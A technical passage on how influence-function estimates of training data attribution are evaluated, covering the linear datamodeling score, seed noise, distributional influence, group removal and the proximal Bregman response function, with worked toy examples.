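5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 for each query, using the same models, and average the correlations.

With τᵢ for the score of example i and θ(S) for the parameters after training on S, the score for one query is

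LDS = ρ( [q(θ(S₁)), …, q(θ(Sₘ))], [g(S₁), …, g(Sₘ)] ), where g(S) = Σ τᵢ over the examples i in S

An influence estimate predicts the change from removing an example, so τᵢ is that estimate with its sign reversed. The rest of the prediction is the same for every subset, so it doesn't affect the ranks.

Park and colleagues report that 100 to 500 models are enough, because the average correlation settles quickly. At 17 seconds each, 500 networks take about 2.4 hours to train on one processor, compared with about 59 days for the 300,000 networks used to estimate the datamodels. Testing 50,000 given scores takes much less computation than estimating them, so Park and colleagues treat datamodels as a computationally demanding "oracle". Their method, TRAK, approximates the network by a linear model in its gradients, compresses those gradients by random projection, and applies a known leave-one-out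 formula for logistic regression. In their LDS measurements, TRAK could match datamodels with a hundredth to a thousandth of the computation.

Retraining on random subsets improves on leave-one-out retraining because the effects it measures are larger. Suppose the true effects of single examples add up and have a standard deviation of s across a training set of N examples. The total over a random subset containing a fraction α of them then has a standard deviation of s√(α(1 − α)N), which is about 112s for half of CIFAR-10. The seed noise stays roughly the same, so matching this signal-to-noise ratio with single removals would take about 12,500 times as many runs per measurement.

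### What the score assumes and ignores

Step 3 assumes that effects add up. Park and colleagues note that additivity is an axiom in datamodels, whereas in influence functions it follows from a first-order expansion in the example weights.

The five-example model has ten subsets of three examples. Training to convergence sets θ₁ to the mean answer, which is 2.67 for the six subsets that contain the 6 and 1 for the other four. The damped influence estimates are 0.75 for the 6 and −0.083 for each 1, so they sum to 0.58 for subsets with the 6 and −0.25 for those without it. These sums rank the subsets correctly, so the LDS is 1, even though the predicted gap of 0.83 is half the true gap of 1.67. Estimates from a truncated solver, from heavier damping or from no curvature matrix would also have an LDS of 1, because each puts the subsets in the same order.

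The true outcomes in this example are exactly additive when every subset has three examples. Replacing a 1 with the 6 then always raises θ₁ by 5/3, but in a dataset of four examples it raises θ₁ by 5/4. Undamped influence estimates at the full-data optimum imply a rise of 5/5, because they are derivatives taken where each example has a weight of one fifth. An additive score that is exact at one subset size can therefore be wrong at another, so α is part of the target's definition. Ilyas and colleagues fitted datamodels with α between 10 and 75 percent and found that the most useful value varied with the setting. An evaluator who trains on random halves is testing how influence estimates extrapolate to datasets half the size, a much larger change than removing one example.

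### How seed noise caps the score

Seed noise limits the LDS of even a perfect estimator, meaning one that predicts the average outcome for every subset exactly. For a given query, let V be the variance of the average outcome across subsets, and σ² the variance between seeds on the same subset. If the evaluator averages K runs per subset, such an estimator has a Pearson correlation with the measurements of

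1 / √(1 + σ²/(KV))

For the query (1, 1) on the subsets of three, V is 0.67 and σ² is 1, so the ceiling is 0.63 with one run per subset and 0.93 with ten. The Spearman correlation has a similar ceiling, but its exact value depends on the shapes of the distributions.

Drawing more subsets makes the estimate of the score more precise but does not raise this ceiling. For a single query and 100 subsets, a rank correlation near zero has a standard error of about 0.1. Averaging over queries reduces this error, but by less than it would if each query had its own retrained models.

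An evaluator can estimate the ceiling by training twice on each subset with independent seeds. The correlation between the two sets of outcomes estimates V/(V + σ²), and its square root is the ceiling for one run. In the example, these are 0.4 and 0.63. Without an estimate of the ceiling, an LDS of 0.5 is hard to interpret, because it could come from a mediocre estimator on a query with little seed noise or a very good one on a query with a lot. The ceiling matters less for comparisons between estimators, provided they are all tested on the same queries and retrained models.

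### Comparing distributions of trained models

Seed noise is an obstacle for the LDS, but Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025) make it part of the target in *Distributional Training Data Attribution*. They regard training as drawing a model at random from a distribution that depends on the dataset, so the estimator has to predict how this distribution changes when an example is removed.

Let X be the query's value after training on the full dataset and Y its value after training without the example, both random because of the seed. Mlodozeniec and colleagues define distributional influence as a difference between the distributions of X and Y, and offer three ways to measure it:

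- mean influence, E(X) − E(Y);
- variance increase, Var(Y) − Var(X);
- Wasserstein influence, the smallest root-mean-square distance by which one must move the values of X to obtain the distribution of Y.

In the five-example model, removing the 6 shifts the distribution without changing its shape, so the first and third measures are both 0.83 and the second is zero.

They can also disagree completely. If we add a sixth training example with input (0, 1) and answer 0, training to convergence takes θ₂ to 0 from any starting value, so the prediction on (1, 1) is 2 in every run. Without the sixth example, the prediction is 2 + c. The mean influence is zero, but removing the example raises the variance from 0 to 1, and the Wasserstein influence is 1. Because the sixth example's loss has no gradient at the optimum, an influence estimate there is also zero. This estimate matches the mean influence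 but does not capture the change in variance.

Mlodozeniec and colleagues found a similar case in a regression task with one input. Removing the example with the largest Wasserstein influence made the predictions far more uncertain but moved the mean only modestly; removing a different example moved the mean most. On MNIST, they used influence functions to choose examples whose removal should reduce the variance between runs, and the variance fell when they retrained without those examples.

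To predict the new distribution without retraining on the reduced dataset, they train several models on the full data, estimate the shift for each, and treat the shifted models as a sample from the new distribution. A good method only has to match the distribution, not predict which model a particular retraining run will produce.

They tested this with leave-one-out retraining on a concrete-strength dataset, using a network with three hidden layers of 128 units, trained for 580 steps. The query was the network's output on one fixed input. For each removed example, they trained many models, with seeds chosen independently of those used for the full dataset. The predictions came from the unrolled derivative, which follows an example's effect through every training step.

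The correlation between single predicted and single retrained outputs was close to zero. The distributions for different removed examples overlapped almost entirely, and their means differed very little. When Mlodozeniec and colleagues compared means instead, the correlation rose with the number of seeds and approached 0.9 with hundreds of seeds. They concluded that leave-one-out retraining is noisy but not broken.

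The ceiling formula shows that noise alone can produce such a pattern. If a perfect estimator's score is capped at 0.9 with 300 seeds, it is capped at about 0.12 with one, so a near-zero correlation from single runs is weak evidence against an estimator. This also matters for interpreting the results of Schioppa and colleagues, who used identical batches in both runs and still saw correlations vanish as training went on. Once two runs have diverged, the difference between them is nearly as noisy as if they had used independent seeds, but the average effect might still be predictable.

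The Concrete experiment does not settle that question for larger networks, because it used a small model, a single query and an estimator that takes far more compute than an influence function. Its remedy also requires a few hundred runs for each removed example, which is infeasible for a language model.

Averaging over seeds also changes which effect is measured. In the single-pass version of the five-example model, the effect of removing the 6 depended on its position in the data. The mean change in θ₁ over its five possible positions is −1, which no single order produces. Someone deciding whether to include the example in future training runs needs this mean, but for a model already in use, an investigator may care more about the effect under the order in which that model saw its data.

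### Scoring more than the mean

Mlodozeniec and colleagues point out that the LDS already measures one kind of distributional influence, because it tests how well a method ranks subsets by their effect on the mean. They propose replacing the mean with the variance or the Wasserstein distance. For each experimental setting, they drew 20 subsets, each missing a tenth of the data, and trained 50 models on each subset, for a total of 1,000 models.

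The measures ranked the subsets differently. On Concrete, 47 percent of the subsets in the top tenth by mean influence were also in the top tenth by Wasserstein influence, and on MNIST 54 percent were. The overlap between mean and variance influence was 8 percent on Concrete and 11 percent on MNIST, about what two random rankings would give. Noise may explain part of this low overlap. A variance estimated from 50 normally distributed values has a standard error of about 20 percent, so if removing a random tenth of the data changes the variance by less than that, the measured ranking is largely arbitrary. Of the methods tested, only the unrolled derivative captured changes in variance.

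The new scores also depend on the size of the predicted shift, unlike a rank correlation of means. With approximate curvature matrices such as EK-FAC, the predicted size is often wrong by a large factor. Mlodozeniec and colleagues correct it with a single multiplier, computed without retraining, and report small improvements. They recommend the Wasserstein version of the score for future benchmarks.

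### Removing a whole group

Random subsets rarely omit all the examples that support one behaviour, which is the case that matters to someone who wants to remove a source, an author or a topic. A random half of the data omits a given group of ten examples about once in a thousand draws, so an LDS computed from 500 subsets would probably include no such case.

The effect of removing a group of examples can differ greatly from the sum of their individual effects. If we remove the four examples with answer 1 from the five-example model one at a time, training to convergence each time, the parameter θ₁ rises from 2 to 2.25, 2.67, 3.5 and finally 6. The first removal adds 0.25 and the last adds 2.5. The total effect is +4, but the four individual leave-one-out effects add up to only +1 and the undamped influence estimates to +0.8. Removing any one example has little effect while the other three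 remain, because they can substitute for it. A linearised estimate for the group, which treats the removal as a single step, also gives +0.8.

Groups can also have large effects in networks where single examples have almost none. Ilyas and colleagues used datamodels to choose which images to remove. For half of the CIFAR-10 test images, removing fewer than 200 training images, or 0.4 percent of the data, made the classifier misclassify them. Mislabelling 35 chosen images had the same effect. The datamodels' predictions remained correlated with the retrained outputs on these subsets, even though the subsets were unlike the random ones used to fit the datamodels.

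### Removing the evidence for a property

The recovery test by Sindlinger and colleagues also removes a whole group, all the sentences with a chosen property. For grammar, they trained a separate model without each of four constructions: reflexives, phrases such as "There are few cars", questions such as "Which girls ran?", and negative polarity items, which are words like "anymore" that normally need a negation. They tested the models on pairs of sentences, one grammatical and one not, and a model passed if it gave the grammatical one the higher probability.

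They considered only facts whose two entities, such as Warsaw and Poland, appeared together in at least ten sentences. For each fact, they removed every sentence that mentioned both entities, as well as sentences that mentioned only one if that entity was not too common. A fact counted as learned if the model ranked the right answer above all alternatives in three different phrasings.

The table gives results for the largest models, trained on 5.6 billion tokens of Common Corpus, a collection of openly licensed text, or on 4.8 billion tokens of Wikipedia. Guessing would score 50 percent on the grammar tests and close to zero on the facts. The last column covers test cases that only the full model passed. It shows what share of the ten sentences ranked highest by the best influence method had the removed property.

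| Removed property | Test cases | Passed by full model | Passed after removal | Passed only by full model | Passed only after removal | Share recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reflexives | 1,000 | 75.0% | 49.9% | 354 | 103 | 30% |
| Negative polarity items | 100 | 86.0% | 54.0% | 33 | 1 | 51% |
| "There are few" | 1,000 | 98.1% | 91.3% | 69 | 1 | 86% |
| "Which girls ran" | 1,000 | 58.7% | 44.5% | 191 | 49 | 50% |
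| Facts, Common Corpus | 601 | 18.8% | 15.1% | 52 | 30 | 35% |
| Facts, Wikipedia | 3,221 | 20.5% | 17.3% | 261 | 158 | 26% |

Removal clearly damaged the models' grammar in most cases, but its effect on facts was small. The full Wikipedia model had learned 659 facts, and the retrained model still passed 398 of them. It also passed 158 that the full model had failed. Sindlinger and colleagues attribute such gains to interference between facts. Without the sentences about Warsaw, for instance, a model is less likely to name it as the capital of the Czech Republic. They removed the evidence for all the learned facts together, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of removing it for any one fact.

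Seed noise could also explain the gains. The models in each pair started with the same parameters but were trained on their data in different orders, and Sindlinger and colleagues could run only one seed. If changes in order produce gains and losses equally often, and if they caused all 158 gains, then about 158 of the 261 losses would be due to chance too. Training a second model on the full corpus in a new order would show how many facts are gained or lost when no data is removed. Accuracy on reflexives also varied erratically with the amount of training data. After removal, it rose from 58.1 to 61.7 percent with 68 million tokens but fell from 74.7 to 30.5 percent with 1.3 billion.

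The recovery rates depend on which test cases are selected using the retrained model. Sindlinger and colleagues compared total probabilities, which favour sentences with fewer tokens, and their tokeniser splits "himself" in two but keeps the other reflexives whole. When they corrected for length, the number of reflexive cases that only the full model passed fell from 354 to 222, and K-FAC's recovery rate rose from 30 to 46 percent, although the influence scores had not changed. Errors in detecting the property also affect the rates. In a hand-checked sample, the filter for questions like "Which girls ran?" found only 62 percent of the true cases, so a sentence counted as a miss may have had the property.

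Even with perfect filters and many seeds, recovering the removed data would be a different task from predicting what the retrained model does. Sindlinger and colleagues scaled every gradient to unit length before comparing them, which prevents a few large gradients from dominating the ranking. The scores are then cosine similarities, and their sum does not predict the change in the model's output. They used the retrained model only to choose the test cases, so the scores never had to match its output.

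An estimator can do well at one task and badly at the other. Suppose 1,000 removed sentences each have an estimated influence of 0.001, while ten sentences that remain have 0.01 each. The ten fill the top of the ranking, so the recovery rate is zero, but the estimated total of 1 for the removed group may be exactly right. Multiplying all the scores by ten would leave the recovery rate unchanged but make a correct total ten times too large.

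The results on facts show the same gap. Among the ten sentences that K-FAC ranked highest for the Wikipedia facts, 66 percent mentioned only one of the two entities and 19 percent mentioned both. As with the near-misses for reflexives, the sentences with one entity may really be influential, if the model answers partly by favouring names that appear often in its training data. To test the estimates as predictions, an evaluator would add up the unnormalised influence of all the removed sentences on a test sentence's log-probability and compare the total with the average change after retraining with several seeds.

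## The proximal response and the proximal Bregman response

The targets described so far all require retraining the model on altered data, and their values depend on the random seed, the starting point and the length of training. Bae and colleagues instead started from the damped formula that practitioners already used and looked for an objective whose response function has that formula as its derivative. Heo, Yun and colleagues (2025), in *Influence Functions for Edge Edits in Non-Convex Graph Neural Networks*, note that Teso and colleagues first proposed the formula as an approximation to the classical influence function, and that Bae and colleagues then supplied the corresponding response function.

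Adding a penalty on distance from the starting parameters gives the proximal response. Replacing the training loss with a measure of how far the model's outputs have moved then gives the proximal Bregman response function (PBRF).

### Damping as a penalty on distance

Suppose for now that training has converged to a minimum θ⋆. The proximal response is the minimiser of the reweighted objective plus a penalty:

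r(ε) = argmin over θ of C(θ) − ε ℓ(θ) + (λ/2)‖θ − θ⋆‖²

At ε = 0, θ⋆ minimises both the training loss and the penalty, so r(0) = θ⋆. Differentiating the zero-gradient condition at ε = 0, as for the original response function, gives

(H + λI) r′(0) = ∇ℓ(θ⋆)

The penalty's second derivative is λ in every direction, so it adds λI to the Hessian. Using the Hessian with this term added therefore gives the exact derivative of the response under a different objective that discourages large parameter changes.

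Damping shrinks the estimated change most in directions of low curvature. In a direction where the Hessian has eigenvalue h, it multiplies the estimated change by h/(h + λ). With λ = 0.2, the estimate keeps 83 percent of the change where h = 1 but only 5 percent where h = 0.01.

In practice, training stops at some θs that is not a minimum, and the penalty measures distance from there. In the five-example model, θs is (1.5, c), λ is 0.2 and removing the example with answer 6 leaves the objective

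0.4(θ₁ − 1)² + 0.1(θ₁ − 1.5)² + 0.1(θ₂ − c)²

Its minimum is at (1.1, c), so the proximal response is a change of −0.4 in θ₁. The penalty also makes the minimum unique, whereas without it every point (1, θ₂) was a minimum.

Earlier work had found that early stopping has a similar effect to the penalty on quadratic objectives. Bae and colleagues therefore suggest thinking of the proximal response as the result of a limited number of gradient steps on the changed data. The match is only approximate, because no single stopping time reproduces the penalty in all directions. In the example, gradient flow on the remaining data takes a further time of about 2.0 to bring θ₁ from 1.5 to 1.1, but in a direction with almost no curvature the matching time would be 1/λ, or 5.

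The value −0.4 still includes the effect of longer training. If we keep all five examples and minimise the training loss plus the penalty, θ₁ rises from 1.5 to 1.92, so the −0.4 is the sum of a drift of +0.42 and a removal effect of −0.82. For one of the examples with answer 1, the proximal response is +0.6, so this ordinary example appears to matter more than the outlier, as it did with a warm start.

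The drift also invalidates the derivation, because θs no longer minimises the objective at ε = 0. Away from a minimum, H + λI may have negative eigenvalues or not be invertible. Schioppa and colleagues found a Hessian eigenvalue of about −5 in their image network, so λ would have to exceed about 5 there to make all the eigenvalues of H + λI positive.

### Making the final parameters optimal

Bae and colleagues solved both problems by changing the first term of the objective. They looked for a replacement for the training loss that resembles it but has its minimum at θs, wherever training happened to stop. Let yᵢˢ = f(θs, xᵢ) be the final model's output on example i, and write Lᵢ(y) for the loss L(y, tᵢ). The Bregman divergence between an output y and yᵢˢ is

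Dᵢ(y, yᵢˢ) = Lᵢ(y) − Lᵢ(yᵢˢ) − ∇Lᵢ(yᵢˢ)ᵀ(y − yᵢˢ)

This is the gap between the loss at y and the tangent to the loss at yᵢˢ. A convex function never falls below its tangents, so the divergence is never negative, and it is zero when y = yᵢˢ. The PBRF is

r(ε) = argmin over θ of (1/N) Σᵢ Dᵢ(f(θ, xᵢ), yᵢˢ) − ε ℓ(θ) + (λ/2)‖θ − θs‖²

The first term penalises changes to the model's outputs on the training set. The second rewards a higher loss on the example whose weight we are reducing. The third penalises changes to the parameters themselves, including changes that leave every training output the same. At ε = 0 only the two penalties remain, and both are zero at the final parameters θs, so θs is a global minimum of the objective even if training was far from finished.

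For a model whose outputs are linear in its parameters, we can say precisely what the first term does. The average divergence is then

C(θ) − C(θs) − ∇C(θs)ᵀ(θ − θs)

This is the original training loss minus its tangent at θs. Subtracting the tangent removes the slope that would have moved the parameters further if training had continued, but leaves the curvature unchanged. In a deep network, the tangent is taken in the space of outputs, so the subtraction no longer has this simple form in the parameters.

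In the five-example model, the divergence is ½(θ₁ − 1.5)² for every example. With the answer-6 example removed, the objective is

½(θ₁ − 1.5)² − 0.1(θ₁ − 6)² + 0.1(θ₁ − 1.5)² + 0.1(θ₂ − c)²

Setting the derivative with respect to θ₁ to zero gives θ₁ = 0.6, a change of −0.9. The table compares this with the other values for λ = 0.2.

| Quantity | Remove the example with answer 6 | Remove an example with answer 1 |
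|---|---|---|
| Warm start, to convergence | −0.5 | +0.75 |
| Proximal response | −0.4 | +0.6 |
| PBRF | −0.9 | +0.1 |
| Damped influence estimate | −0.75 | +0.083 |

The damped estimate has the same sign as the PBRF in both columns but is a sixth smaller in magnitude. Under both measures, the outlier has nine times the effect of an ordinary example. The solver introduces no error here, so the shortfall comes entirely from approximating a curved path by its tangent.

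The PBRF gives θ₁ a value of 0.6, although all four remaining examples have the answer 1. Training on all five examples had also stopped short, at 1.5 instead of 2, and a cold start of the same length without the outlier reached only 0.67. The PBRF is close to that partly trained model, but with another λ it would be further away.

### The soft-label reading

Bae and colleagues give a second interpretation of the divergence term. For squared error and cross-entropy, penalising the divergence is equivalent to training with the final model's own predictions in place of the correct answers. These predictions are called soft labels because, for a classifier, they are probabilities instead of a single class.

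For squared error, expanding the definition gives Dᵢ = ½(y − yᵢˢ)². The correct answer tᵢ cancels out, leaving the squared error with yᵢˢ as the answer.

For cross-entropy, let y be the vector of scores (logits) that the network assigns to the classes, and p the probabilities computed from them. The loss is log Σₖ exp(yₖ) − tᵀy, where t is 1 for the correct class and 0 elsewhere. The label appears only in the linear term −tᵀy, and subtracting a tangent removes linear terms. The result is

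Dᵢ = Σₖ pₖˢ log(pₖˢ / pₖ)

where pˢ holds the final model's probabilities. This is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. It equals the cross-entropy with pˢ as the label, minus a constant.

Suppose the final model gives the correct class in a two-class problem a probability of 0.9. Moving to 0.99 would lower the ordinary loss from 0.105 to 0.010 but raise the divergence from 0 to 0.14, because any departure from the soft label of 0.9 counts as an error. The divergence therefore penalises a candidate solution for fitting the training data better than the final model does, as well as for fitting it worse.

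The labels of the other examples therefore affect the PBRF only through the final model. In the five-example model, if we changed the four labels of 1 to any other values but θs stayed at 1.5, the response would still be −0.9.

### Why the damped estimate is the exact derivative

The remaining task is to differentiate the PBRF at ε = 0. The gradient of one divergence with respect to the parameters is

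Jᵢ(θ)ᵀ [∇Lᵢ(f(θ, xᵢ)) − ∇Lᵢ(yᵢˢ)]

Differentiating again with the product rule gives two parts. One comes from the change in the bracket and equals JᵢᵀHᵢJᵢ, where Hᵢ is the second derivative of the loss with respect to the outputs. The other comes from the change in the Jacobian Jᵢ(θ), and each of its terms contains an entry of the bracket as a factor. At θs the bracket is zero, so the second part vanishes. Averaging over the examples gives

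(1/N) Σᵢ JᵢᵀHᵢJᵢ = G

The second part is zero for the PBRF's divergence term at θs, so the Hessian of that term is exactly the Gauss-Newton Hessian there. For the original training loss, the bracket would be just ∇Lᵢ(f(θ, xᵢ)), which is not zero unless the model fits the example perfectly, so dropping the second part is an approximation.

Any penalty minimised at yᵢˢ would make θs optimal, but the Bregman divergence also has the same second derivative as the loss. With a cross-entropy loss, penalising the squared distance between outputs would replace G with the average of JᵢᵀJᵢ.

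The distance penalty adds λI, and the removed example adds nothing at ε = 0. Repeating the steps used for the proximal response gives

(G + λI) r′(0) = ∇ℓ(θs)

Multiplying the solution by ε gives the commonly used damped influence estimate. Its derivation no longer requires a converged model, an invertible Hessian or a unique minimum of the training loss.

The published derivations differ in scope. Bae and colleagues differentiate this way for linear models, where the Jacobian is constant and the second part is zero everywhere. For networks, they show that the damped estimate solves a linearised version of the PBRF. Grosse and colleagues state the derivative for general networks, with a minus sign because they add weight to the example. Barez and colleagues apply the implicit function theorem and conclude that the damped estimate is "exactly the derivative of the PBRF". They assume that the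 network's outputs have two continuous derivatives. Many networks use rectified linear units, which replace negative values with zero and so have a kink there. For these networks, the result holds near θs if no training input puts a unit exactly at its kink, but the path to ε = 1/N may still cross kinks.

The main text of Bae and colleagues' paper squares the distance in the penalty, but two equations in the appendix omit the square, which could mislead someone implementing the method. With an unsquared distance, the penalty has a kink at θs, and for small enough ε the minimiser would not move.

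### Computing the response by optimisation

The PBRF has no closed formula for a neural network, so an evaluator has to minimise the objective numerically. The procedure resembles fine-tuning. The evaluator keeps a frozen copy of the final model to supply the outputs yᵢˢ, starts a second copy at θs and trains it by gradient descent. For a batch of examples, the gradient is

average over the batch of Jᵢᵀ[∇Lᵢ(f(θ, xᵢ)) − ∇Lᵢ(yᵢˢ)] − ε∇ℓ(θ) + λ(θ − θs)

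In the first step, only the middle term is nonzero, so the step raises the loss on the removed example. As the outputs and parameters move away from their original values, the other two terms grow until together they balance the middle term.

Bae and colleagues trained each base network for K epochs. Then, separately for each of 20 randomly chosen training examples, they minimised the PBRF objective from θs for K/2 epochs, usually at a tenth of the base learning rate.

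The PBRF has much less noise than retraining. At ε = 0, every batch has a gradient of exactly zero at θs, so the parameters stay there whatever the order of the data. In ordinary training, individual batches keep moving the parameters even at a minimum of the full loss. When ε is small, the random part of the PBRF's gradient shrinks along with the response, so an evaluator can measure a small effect without averaging over hundreds of seeds. This assumes that the network's outputs are deterministic, which rules out techniques such as dropout. For very large datasets, rounding errors could still limit how small an effect can be measured.

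The optimisation must also run long enough. In the five-example model, gradient flow on the PBRF objective changes θ₁ by −0.9(1 − e⁻ˢ) after time s. Running for half the original training time changes it by only −0.45, and doing so at a tenth of the learning rate changes it by only −0.06. This example exaggerates the problem because the base model stopped after very little training. But a correlation across examples would not reveal the problem, since every response shrinks by the same factor. In a network, directions with little curvature converge most slowly, so stopping early acts like extra damping. Checking that the gradient of the objective has become small is safer than fixing the number of epochs in advance.

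The PBRF requires a separate optimisation for each removed example. With the settings above, 20 removals take as many epochs as ten complete training runs. It is therefore practical for checking a sample of influence estimates but too slow to replace them.

### Damping belongs to the target

The PBRF depends on λ, sometimes strongly. The table gives the change in θ₁ from removing the example with answer 6.

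| λ | Proximal response | PBRF | Damped influence estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | −0.49 | −1.10 | −0.88 |
| 0.2 | −0.40 | −0.90 | −0.75 |
| 1 | −0.22 | −0.50 | −0.45 |
| 5 | −0.07 | −0.16 | −0.15 |

As λ approaches zero, the PBRF approaches −1.125. Training from a cold start gave the same value when it stopped at the same gradient size, because the undamped objective is minimised where the remaining examples have that same gradient.

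The estimate's relative error also falls as λ grows, from 20 percent in the first row to 3 percent in the last, because a larger penalty keeps the parameters in a region where the tangent is accurate. An evaluator who reports close agreement with the PBRF therefore has to report λ too, since a large enough λ will make almost any model's response look linear.

*If influence functions are not approximating leave-one-out*, an online essay about the uses of influence functions, reports Roger Grosse's remark that the value of λ did not greatly affect the result. The table is compatible with this if the result is a ranking. The PBRFs for an answer-1 example and the outlier shrink in the same proportion, so their ratio stays at nine whatever the value of λ. In a network with many directions of different curvature, λ can also change the ranking. *Steering by Influence* notes that as λ goes to infinity,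 the score reduces to the similarity of two gradients and no longer depends on curvature.

### When removal leaves no global minimum

Setting ε = 1/N creates a difficulty that does not arise for small ε. The removed example appears twice in the objective, once in the average divergence and once in the term −εℓ(θ). With y for the model's output on that example, yˢ for its original output and L for its loss, the two terms add up to

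(1/N)[L(y) − L(yˢ) − ∇L(yˢ)ᵀ(y − yˢ)] − (1/N)L(y) = −(1/N)[L(yˢ) + ∇L(yˢ)ᵀ(y − yˢ)]

The loss at y has cancelled. The remaining term is linear in the output, so its gradient with respect to the output stays constant however far the output has moved. In the five-example model, this term has a slope of 0.9 in θ₁. The other four divergences and the distance penalty together have a curvature of 1, so the minimum is at −0.9, as before.

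With squared error or cross-entropy, the objective for a linear model always has a minimum, because the distance penalty grows quadratically and eventually outweighs any linear function of the parameters. In a deep network, the output can grow faster than the square of the parameters. Suppose the output on the removed example is the product of three weights, a·b·c, while the other examples share b and c but have a different first weight, a′. If we multiply a, b and c by a large number s and divide a′ by s², the outputs on the other examples stay the same and the distance penalty grows like s², but the removed example's output grows like s³. Unless the final model fits that example perfectly, we can choose the sign of a so that the linear term falls without limit. The objective then has no global minimum, so the PBRF as written does not exist.

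With cross-entropy, this can happen before the example is fully removed. The terms for the removed example are bounded below only while ε is at most 1/N times the probability that the final model gives to the correct class. If the model gets the example badly wrong, that probability is close to zero, so even a very small ε exceeds the limit.

Grosse and colleagues describe the proximal Bregman objective as well defined even for incompletely trained networks with more parameters than the data can determine. Their convention adds weight to an example, which keeps every term nonnegative, so the objective is bounded below. Removing an example subtracts weight instead, so it is safer to define the target locally. For small ε, the implicit function theorem guarantees a unique smooth path of minima starting at θs. The target is the point on that path at ε = 1/N, if the path extends that far.

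Gradient descent from θs usually moves toward this nearby minimum, but it is not guaranteed to reach it. The objective for a deep network can have several local minima, even when a global minimum exists. An evaluator can raise ε from 0 to 1/N in small steps, or repeat the optimisation with different batch orders, and check whether the results agree.

### What a local response leaves out

Someone who asks which documents taught a model a certain behaviour usually wants to know how a model trained without them would behave. The PBRF is narrower and describes only how the parameters would shift if we pushed the finished model away from fitting those documents while holding its other outputs in place. This difference prompts the objection in the title of *If influence functions are not approximating leave-one-out, how are they supposed to help?* A reader of *Influence functions*, a post explaining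 the method of Grosse and colleagues, likewise asked why anyone interested in leave-one-out retraining should care about the proximal Bregman objective.

According to a comment on the essay, learning an example and then raising the loss on it is not equivalent to never having learned from it. This is the clearest reason to doubt that the PBRF and retraining coincide. The sixth example added earlier to the five-example model, with input (0, 1) and answer 0, shows how far they can differ. Its gradient is zero once training has converged, so its PBRF is zero for every positive λ. Retraining without it leaves θ₂ at its starting value c instead of 0. If c is 3, the predictions of the retrained model and the model that the PBRF describes differ by 3 on the input (1, 1).

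Larger changes during training, such as phase transitions, raise the same problem. In a phase transition, a network's behaviour or internal organisation changes abruptly, for example when it first acquires a general method for a task it had been solving by memorisation. If some examples triggered the transition, a model trained without them might never go through it. But by the end of training, the new organisation may no longer depend on those examples, and pushing the model away from them would not undo it. For this reason, Grosse and colleagues expect their own estimates to miss the formation of complex circuits and large reorganisations.

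Defenders of the PBRF reply, first, that retraining is itself a flawed standard. Bae and colleagues call influence estimates "arguably more useful than LOO [leave-one-out] retraining" to the extent that the mismatch between the two comes from training for longer. This is a good argument against warm-start retraining of a partly trained model. It has less force against two-stage retraining, which removes the effect of the extra training without tying the parameters to θs. It also does not address the sixth example, where training had converged and no drift remained.

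Bae and colleagues also argue that the uses that motivated influence functions seldom need the exact result of retraining. Someone looking for influential or mislabelled examples needs only a ranking that puts the right ones near the top. This argument is plausible for finding examples to inspect, but weaker for data poisoning, which Bae and colleagues also include. A poisoning attack succeeds only if the victim's own training run on the altered data produces the intended behaviour, so the result of retraining matters.

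A reply in the comments on *Influence functions* concedes that the PBRF would miss data that had caused a phase transition, and more modestly proposes reading the scores as evidence of what kind of information the model extracts from text of a certain type. This reading has some outside support. Grosse and colleagues found that the influence of a training sequence fell almost to zero when its key phrases came in the opposite order from the query. *If influence functions are not approximating leave-one-out* later added, as evidence in favour, that this correctly predicted a failure of language models to generalise from "A is B" to "B is A", but it still asks for predictions about removing chosen examples, checked by retraining. The successful prediction concerned a whole class of training text, so it does not show that the estimates are right about the effect of removing particular documents.

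### Finding mislabelled images

To support the claim that a ranking is often enough, Bae and colleagues tested whether the PBRF can find mislabelled data. They took a tenth of the MNIST training set, gave random labels to 10 percent of the images, and trained a network with two hidden layers of 1,024 units on this data. They scored each image by its self-influence, which is how much removing the image changes the loss on that same image. They computed the scores once from the PBRF and once from influence functions with a damping of 0.001.

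A person who inspects images in order of their PBRF scores finds over 80 percent of the mislabelled ones after looking at 20 percent of the data. At least two in five of the inspected images are then mislabelled, compared with one in ten images picked at random. *If influence functions are not approximating leave-one-out* reports that the 10 percent most suspicious images include about 60 percent of the mislabelled ones. Bae and colleagues report that influence functions also beat random inspection, so this fast estimate can be used to find mislabelled images too.

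The experiment shows that a score can be useful without predicting retraining, but it does not show that the score's success depends on anything specific to the PBRF, because random inspection was the only baseline. A simpler method would sort the images by training loss, which requires no optimisation or linear solve. In the five-example model, the PBRF multiplies every example's own loss by 1.44 when that example is removed. The loss on the answer-6 example rises from 10.1 to 14.6, and the loss on an answer-1 example from 0.125 to 0.18. Sorting by self-influence therefore gives the same order as sorting by training loss. In a real network the two orders would differ, particularly if the network had memorised the wrong labels and reduced their loss almost to zero, and only a direct comparison could show which order finds more errors.

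The test also provides no evidence about the size of the predicted effects or about effects on other inputs. Self-influence compares an image with itself, whereas most applications trace a prediction back to different training examples. Bae and colleagues did not compare the ranking with one from leave-one-out retraining, so the experiment cannot show whether the PBRF is a better or worse guide to label errors than retraining.

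### How later work uses the PBRF

Heo and colleagues extended the target to cover adding or deleting one edge in the graph used by a graph neural network, which makes predictions about nodes by passing information along edges. They kept the two penalties but replaced the removed example's loss with the difference between the training nodes' losses on the original and edited graphs. The minimiser is a set of parameters near θs that does worse on the original graph and better on the edited one. Because the model also uses the edges when it makes a prediction, deleting one changes the outputs even if the parameters stay fixed. Heo and colleagues therefore added a separate term for this direct effect, which the PBRF does not include.

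Work from 2026 mostly uses the PBRF to justify the damped Gauss-Newton formula. Barez and colleagues introduce it in their survey to avoid the unrealistic assumptions of the classical derivation, then turn to methods for approximating G. The PBRF derivation justifies the formula as a local response, but it provides no evidence that the scores predict retraining. Neither do the high correlations that Bae and colleagues measured between influence estimates and the PBRF.

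*Steering by Influence* uses the PBRF in a setting where retraining hardly matters. Activation steering changes a language model's internal activations during generation to strengthen or suppress a concept such as toxicity. Earlier methods weighted all examples of the concept equally when computing the shift, whereas *Steering by Influence* weights them by influence scores computed separately for each layer. The paper credits Bae and colleagues with showing that the damped formula is exact for the PBRF, and interprets a high score as a sign that giving the example more weight would strengthen the concept with little change to the model's other behaviour.

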